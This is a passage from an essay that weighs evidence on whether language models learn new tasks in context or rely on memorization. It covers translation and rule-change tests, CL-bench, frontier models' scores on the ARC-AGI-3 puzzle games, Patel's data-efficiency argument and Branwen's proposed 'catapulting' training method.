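The team also trained a small translation model on the book's example sentences. It scored 34.2 translating into Kalamang, almost the same as Gemini with the whole book, but did worse translating into English. Grammatical explanations also showed no benefit in tests on Nepali and Guarani, which Gemini had probably seen a little of in training.

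Gemini still learned something from the prompt, since it had no Kalamang to retrieve and its scores more than doubled. This was task learning on a larger scale than swapping two labels. Gemini mostly learned which words correspond, and it could combine that with translation skill acquired from other languages. It could also make some use of grammatical information. When the team replaced the explanations with a list of grammatical features, such as rules of word order, Gemini got slightly better at telling real Kalamang sentences from scrambled ones.

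This makes Aschenbrenner's comparison with human efficiency look weak. A person who learns from a grammar book can apply a stated rule to a sentence unlike any of the examples, but Aycock and colleagues found no evidence that Gemini did so when translating. They tested two language models from 2024, Gemini 1.5 Flash and a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1, and newer ones might make better use of the explanations. In principle, a model can learn from context without having stored any language. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) trained a network on purely synthetic data, and its predictions of Wikipedia text in six languages improved steadily as it processed more of the text, though they remained worse than those of ordinary language models.

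### Familiar tasks with altered rules

In 2020 nostalgebraist wanted someone to try GPT-3 on made-up arithmetics. Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, ran a similar test on later models by changing the rules of familiar tasks, such as asking for addition in base 9, where 7 + 5 is written 13. GPT-4 did better than chance on the altered tasks but consistently worse than on the originals. The above-chance results suggest that it wasn't only reciting, and the drop suggests that its grasp of the rules wasn't fully general. People also make more mistakes in base 9, though, so some drop is not a sign of memorization. De Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, concluded that in-context learning does count as learning but generalizes poorly to unseen tasks.

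The largest recent test of this kind uses whole documents instead of single rules. In *CL-bench*, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had experts write 500 contexts with information that models could not have learned in pretraining. Some experts invented a legal system for a fictional country or a new programming language, while others altered real scientific definitions or drew on obscure manuals. The models had to use the new material to decide cases, write code or troubleshoot equipment. Without the context, a model solved under 1% of the tasks. With it, ten leading models solved 17.2% on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. The average was 11.8% on tasks that required finding a pattern in data or working through a simulation.

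Those figures support the critics less strongly than they seem to, because the scoring is strict. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks benchmarks, points out that a task counts as solved only if the answer passes every item on its checklist. A checklist has 16.6 items on average, so a model that passed each item independently 92% of the time would solve only about a quarter of the tasks. Real failures come in clusters, so GPT-5.1 probably passed fewer than 92% of the items, but its score of 23.7% is compatible with a model that learns most of what it reads.

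The benchmark also tests rule-learning less than its design suggests. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced the checklist items to their sources and found that the context or task explicitly stated 71.6% of them, while only 2% had to be inferred from examples. Dou and colleagues themselves found that models often failed by ignoring what was in the context. Much of the shortfall is therefore a failure to keep track of many explicit instructions, which is a serious weakness in practice but different from being unable to learn a new rule. The scores date from February 2026, and newer models may do better.

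*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) tests learning more directly. The prompt contains a sequence of words generated by a random walk over a hidden layout, so consecutive words are neighbours in the layout. The model has to work out the layout from the sequence, then use it in a new task. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 did better than openly available models when the layout was a line, but their accuracy collapsed on a grid. Most of the models still predicted the next word of the walk reasonably well, so they had picked up some of the structure. But they could not use it in the new task, whereas a person who had learned the grid would be able to do both.

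### When a prompt fails

Branwen answers negative results like these by arguing that sampling from a model can prove that it knows something but not that it doesn't, because a failure may be due to the prompt. He therefore asks whether any prompt works. He had good reasons for this view in 2020. Brown and colleagues had tried several wordings of a test that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and GPT-3 never did better than chance. Others later found prompts that took it above 70%. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, two prominent critics, had collected failures through a game built on a modified GPT-3. When another researcher gave the original model the same questions, it answered half of them correctly.

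Taken literally, the reply makes the claim impossible to refute, since there is always another prompt to try. But Branwen is willing to consider that the model can't do a task once he has checked for four common causes of failure: too little room in the prompt, poor wording, the grouping of letters into chunks, and bad luck in sampling. He has also reported a clear negative result. He tested GPT-3 on parity, which means judging whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones, and the probabilities it assigned to the two answers stayed at almost exactly 50:50 however many examples he added.

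nostalgebraist agrees that prompting underestimates what a model knows, but he sees a bias in the other direction too. Someone who tries many prompts and keeps the best is contributing their own knowledge of the task, and the result measures the person and the model together. He would rather train the model briefly on the task, so that it has a reason to use whatever ability it has. If it still fails, the ability is probably missing. This works well for stored skills, but it changes the weights or adds new ones, so it cannot show whether the model would have learned the task from a prompt.

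The reply has a more basic limitation as a defence of general meta-learning, because it concerns what GPT-3 already knew. If GPT-3 fails a test and then passes when the prompt is reworded, the ability must already have been in its weights, and the new prompt only located it. Such results show that GPT-3 was more capable than its critics thought, but they are cases of task recognition.

A failure to learn is harder to explain away if the prompt contains everything needed, people can do the task from the same text, and the researchers fix the wordings they will try in advance. CL-bench partly meets these conditions. *Agentic Context Learning* could trace 95.5% of the requirements to the task or its context, and twelve methods for improving on a plain prompt brought only limited gains, so poor wording is not a convincing explanation there. Even so, such a failure is evidence only against the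 model that failed. The scaling hypothesis is about what happens as models grow, so refuting it would take a series of larger models that fail on the same sort of task without improving.

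## How frontier systems handle unfamiliar tasks, and how much data they need

ARC-AGI-3, Chollet's latest puzzle test, lets researchers compare successive frontier models on the same kind of unfamiliar task. Branwen had asked for a benchmark like this in 2020. When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the leading models scored below 1%. By September, one of them had scored 99.9%.

### Games without instructions

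The test consists of 135 small handmade video games. A player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and has at most seven controls: five keys, an undo button and a click on any cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later ones combine rules the player has already encountered.

According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the designers left letters, numbers and recognizable objects out of the games, so players can rely only on basic ideas such as symmetry, collision and gravity. They treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions. They ran up to a million random moves on each game to check that luck alone would not get a player past the first level.

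The score depends on how many moves a player needs. Thinking does not count as a move, so someone who works out a rule from a couple of experiments does far better than someone who tries everything. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, had about 500 members of the public play the games. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the human baseline as the median number of moves among the people who completed a level. The foundation says humans can solve 100% of the games, by which it means that at least two untrained people solved each one, though a typical person might not solve them all.

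ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 replays to find out why two earlier models scored 0.43% and 0.18%. The most common failure was to identify what a key did without working out what it was for. In one game, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth move that one key rotated a container, and by its sixth that another dipped the container in paint. It never inferred that it should turn the container the right way and then dip it to copy a pattern on the screen.

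The models also mistook new games for old ones, such as Tetris, Frogger and Pong. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 misidentified one game as Breakout and wasted its moves playing it that way. This is how Chollet's lookup table would behave. Finishing a level could also reinforce a mistake. Opus finished the first level of another game in 37 moves despite wrongly inferring that a click teleported its character. It kept that theory throughout the next level, which required pushing and matching shapes.

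### From under 1% to 100%

Scores then rose quickly:

| Model | Standard harness | Developer's own settings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Claude Opus 5 set its record in July (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026), and Astra set its own in September. In December, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with its developer's settings (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026).

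The two columns differ in what a model can retain between moves. The standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes and discards the rest of its reasoning after each move. OpenAI's settings keep that reasoning and condense older material when the record gets long. OpenAI ran the 38.3% test itself. Chollet responded that general settings available to every customer are fair, but a harness containing knowledge of the benchmark is not, as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra's 99.9% is a fair result by that rule.

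It is also the better measure of in-context learning, because people playing the games can remember what they were thinking a moment ago. The gap between 62.7% and 99.9%, however, suggests that Astra could not always record what it had learned in its notes. ARC Prize thinks a future system with fully human-level generality should succeed with the standard harness.

With its developer's settings, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected machines to keep needing more exploration than people even after they could finish the games. Chollet said progress was twice as fast as he had predicted, and he brought forward his forecast for human-level AI, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026).

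The replays show part of Astra's method, which was to invent a shorthand for each game that recorded where objects were, how long each moving part was and the required order of moves. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Gary Marcus, who has argued for years that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, accepted reports of "a genuine advance" and felt vindicated by the shorthand. He thought the key question was how robust the ability is, which the games could not settle.

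### What produced the jump

Astra is very unlikely to have retrieved memorized answers. ARC Prize scores models on unpublished games, and a model that tried known games one by one until it found a match would use far more moves than a person. This is strong evidence against the simplest form of the memorization critique.

The memorization critique could still be right in a subtler form, if Astra learned during training how to learn this sort of game. Kirsch and colleagues trained small networks on thousands of scrambled-digit tasks, and the networks could then learn new tasks of the same kind. A developer could do something similar on a larger scale by generating thousands of puzzle games and rewarding a model for solving them.

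Something like this probably happened with the two earlier tests in the series. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them and train on the solutions that pass a check, until the training data cover most of the kinds of puzzle the test might contain. As evidence, it cites a run in which Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's number code for colours, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark.

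Nobody outside the laboratories knows whether they prepared their models for ARC-AGI-3 in the same way. Anthropic had the opportunity, because it developed Opus 5 after the format became public. Guanghan Ning tested Opus 5 on Witness, his private collection of puzzle games, and found much smaller gains than on ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a conventional puzzle before its first move, but did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Greg Kamradt, who helped create ARC-AGI-3, replied that one bad game could be an isolated lapse and that Opus 5 had improved across Witness as a whole. Ning agreed that the gains were real, though smaller, so his results are better evidence that preparation inflated the ARC-AGI-3 score than that it explains all of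 it.

Astra's ranking differs across broader tests. Pixel Magazine reports that Epoch AI's index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks, put it ahead of 267 other models. On the index of another testing company, Artificial Analysis, it only tied with GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had beaten by 55 points on ARC-AGI-3's standard harness.

The scores also don't measure how much pretraining contributed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits work on pretraining, alignment and reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that pretraining alone did little even on Chollet's original puzzles. As of March 2026, models that answered without first reasoning step by step still did poorly on them, and scores had risen only after models learned to reason first. This is a problem for Branwen's 2020 argument that predicting text would be enough.

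One Astra run complicates this, because the model scored 96.7% with its reasoning effort set to "none" and the developer's settings switched on. But that run cost over $23,000, more than the run at maximum effort, so Astra was presumably writing a lot or making many moves. Astra had also been through all of its reinforcement learning, so the result doesn't show what a model with pretraining alone can do.

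These games may not require frontier scale. Tufa Labs won a separate ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, and Faisal reports that all the winning systems can run offline. The result is not comparable with Astra's because competitors can build their systems around the games, but it shows that a well-designed specialized system can score highly.

The games are also more constrained and predictable than most work. ARC Prize notes that they are tightly bounded, with fixed goals and deterministic rules. The same move in the same position always has the same effect, so one experiment can answer a question that would take many trials in a noisy setting.

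Results on open-ended work are mixed. OpenAI reports that Astra had helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics before its release. A model cannot retrieve a solution that nobody has written, though "helped" could mean that people did much of the work. Marcus expected Astra to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks and to do best in fields where answers can be checked reliably. Newer models still have trouble with ordinary office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's own staff, and none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

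### The cost of getting there

ARC-AGI-3's score covers only what a model does once a game begins. It leaves out everything the model needed beforehand, which Chollet's definition of intelligence would include. Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Branwen in 2024, centres his objection in *The data black hole at the center of AI* on what models need beforehand.

Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million tokens by adulthood. Frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, roughly 100,000 to a million times as much. The gap is smaller for driving. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, and even if all 16 years of earlier life count as practice, self-driving cars have needed at least a thousand times more data.

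Patel considers several excuses for the models. One is that evolution did the equivalent of pretraining for us. But the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, of which only 1–2% codes for proteins, while a frontier model takes up terabytes, so we cannot have inherited anything like a set of trained weights. Another is that children also take in huge amounts of sight and sound. He answers that blind and deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else.

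The raw comparison is still somewhat unfair, because a model's extra text also gives it breadth that no person has. Patel's argument about later training avoids this problem. A well-educated person does not need a hundred professors to learn another programming language. By his account, a pretrained model needs work from hundreds of experts for each new skill, even formatting Word documents, and may attempt each practice problem hundreds or thousands of times. His evidence is partly the job advertisements of companies that sell such data. These show what laboratories are willing to buy, but a laboratory might pay for a thousand examples to make a skill reliable when far fewer would have taught the basics.

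The remaining excuse is size. Larger models learn more from each piece of text, and the human brain has perhaps 100 trillion connections, against Patel's rough figure of 5 trillion weights for a frontier model. Patel tests this with the Chinchilla scaling law, a formula that DeepMind researchers published in 2022 for how well a model predicts text:

error = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are fitted constants. When a developer splits a computing budget optimally between N and D, the second term is β/α times the third. The published exponents are about 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β, so the ratio is about 0.82. In an infinitely large model the second term would vanish, and the third could grow to 1.82 times its size without raising the total error. The model would then need 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5, times less data, which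 Patel rounds to ten. It would still need thousands or millions of times more data than a human, and he concludes that humans are on a different scaling curve.

Astra's results show that a system can learn a new game in fewer moves than a person, even though the same kind of system needs trillions of tokens in training. In 2024 Aschenbrenner wrote that developers were approaching a "data wall", the point at which they would run out of useful internet text. He also described a "missing middle" between pretraining, which changes the weights permanently but covers its text superficially, and in-context learning, which is quick but lasts only as long as the prompt. The missing middle would be like a student working slowly through a textbook. Aschenbrenner expected reinforcement learning, synthetic data and self-play, in which a system practises against itself, to fill this gap.

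The laboratories turned to reinforcement learning, and the models improved greatly. Patel thinks this overcame the shortage of training data by generating more. A model makes many attempts, a checker picks out the good ones, and the model trains on those, though it still needs far more practice than a student does.

Patel does not think this must hold the industry back. A company pays to train a model once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions, so it can afford extremely wasteful training. The difficulty is with jobs full of problems that nobody could have prepared for. He doubts that models will replace software engineers soon, and bets that demand for engineers will be higher in 2028.

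### Branwen's second proposal

Branwen accepts much of this objection. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, an essay he drafted in 2024 and released in June 2026, he still calls the scaling paradigm "broadly correct", but he lists anomalies it does not explain. One is that humans learn from vastly less data than language models do, and he rejects the usual excuses for much the same reasons as Patel. Another is that the models make baffling errors on subjects that their training text covered well.

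In 2020 he argued that a model which predicted text as well as a person would have to understand what a person understands. He now thinks that even GPT-2 was probably better than people at predicting the next word, though it plainly lacked their understanding. He writes that "something is clearly missing" from the simple story about pretraining, and suggests that people are better at predicting the words that matter.

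He also gives an explanation much like the memorization critique. In his account, training settles on the nearest solution that predicts well, which is usually a mixture of memorized data and statistical shortcuts. That solution works on material similar to the training data but fails on less similar material. Unlike the critics, he calls these tricks genuinely intelligent and thinks ordinary neural networks can do better without any special mechanism copied from the brain.

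Branwen's remedy builds on an effect called grokking. A small network trained on an arithmetic problem first memorizes the examples and fails on new ones. If training continues long enough, with a penalty on large weights, the network sometimes switches to a general rule. Branwen argues that a memorized solution depends on precise weights, while many different settings of the weights can express the rule. As training keeps changing the weights, the network is therefore more likely to reach the rule and stay there.

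He proposes to keep the network moving by alternating between very large and small weight adjustments, which he calls "catapulting" in his title. The network would have more than 10 trillion weights, possibly more than 100 trillion, which he hopes would give it smooth routes between solutions. It would train on only about 100 million words, chosen to be as varied as possible so that memorizing would help little.

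Branwen labels his confidence in the idea "unlikely", but rates its importance 10, the top of his scale. The small-model experiments give it mixed support. Singh and colleagues found that a penalty on large weights seemed to stop in-context learning from fading, which fits his emphasis on such pressure. But Raventós and colleagues found that making transformers wider or deeper made them more likely to memorize, so a giant network trained on very little text could memorize it unless the unusual training prevented that.

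Readers on LessWrong replied with Patel's calculation that even an infinitely large model would still need about a tenth of the data, so making models enormous cannot close the gap. Branwen argues in his essay that existing scaling measurements do not apply to such a different training method. That is a reasonable answer, since the Chinchilla formula describes models trained in the standard way and was not meant to find the least data a network could learn from, but it also means that no existing trend supports his proposal.

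Goedecke, in *Overtraining as the path to human-like AI*, is sympathetic but notes some discouraging results. BabyLM, a yearly contest to train good models on very little text, has run for four years without producing a leap in generalization, and an experiment with a 9-billion-weight model did not produce one either. Branwen could answer that these models were far too small. Goedecke also questions grokking itself, because its clearest examples involve a simple underlying rule, and nobody knows whether language has rules that deep.

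A full attempt might cost $3–10 billion, according to an AI model's estimate quoted by Goedecke, and could look like a failure for months before anything happened. Branwen suggests starting with arithmetic. Researchers would train some small models in the usual way and others by catapulting, set aside the hardest 0.1% of problems, and measure how quickly errors on those problems fall as training increases. If errors fell faster with catapulting, the method would be worth trying on language, even if the catapulted models were still worse on average.
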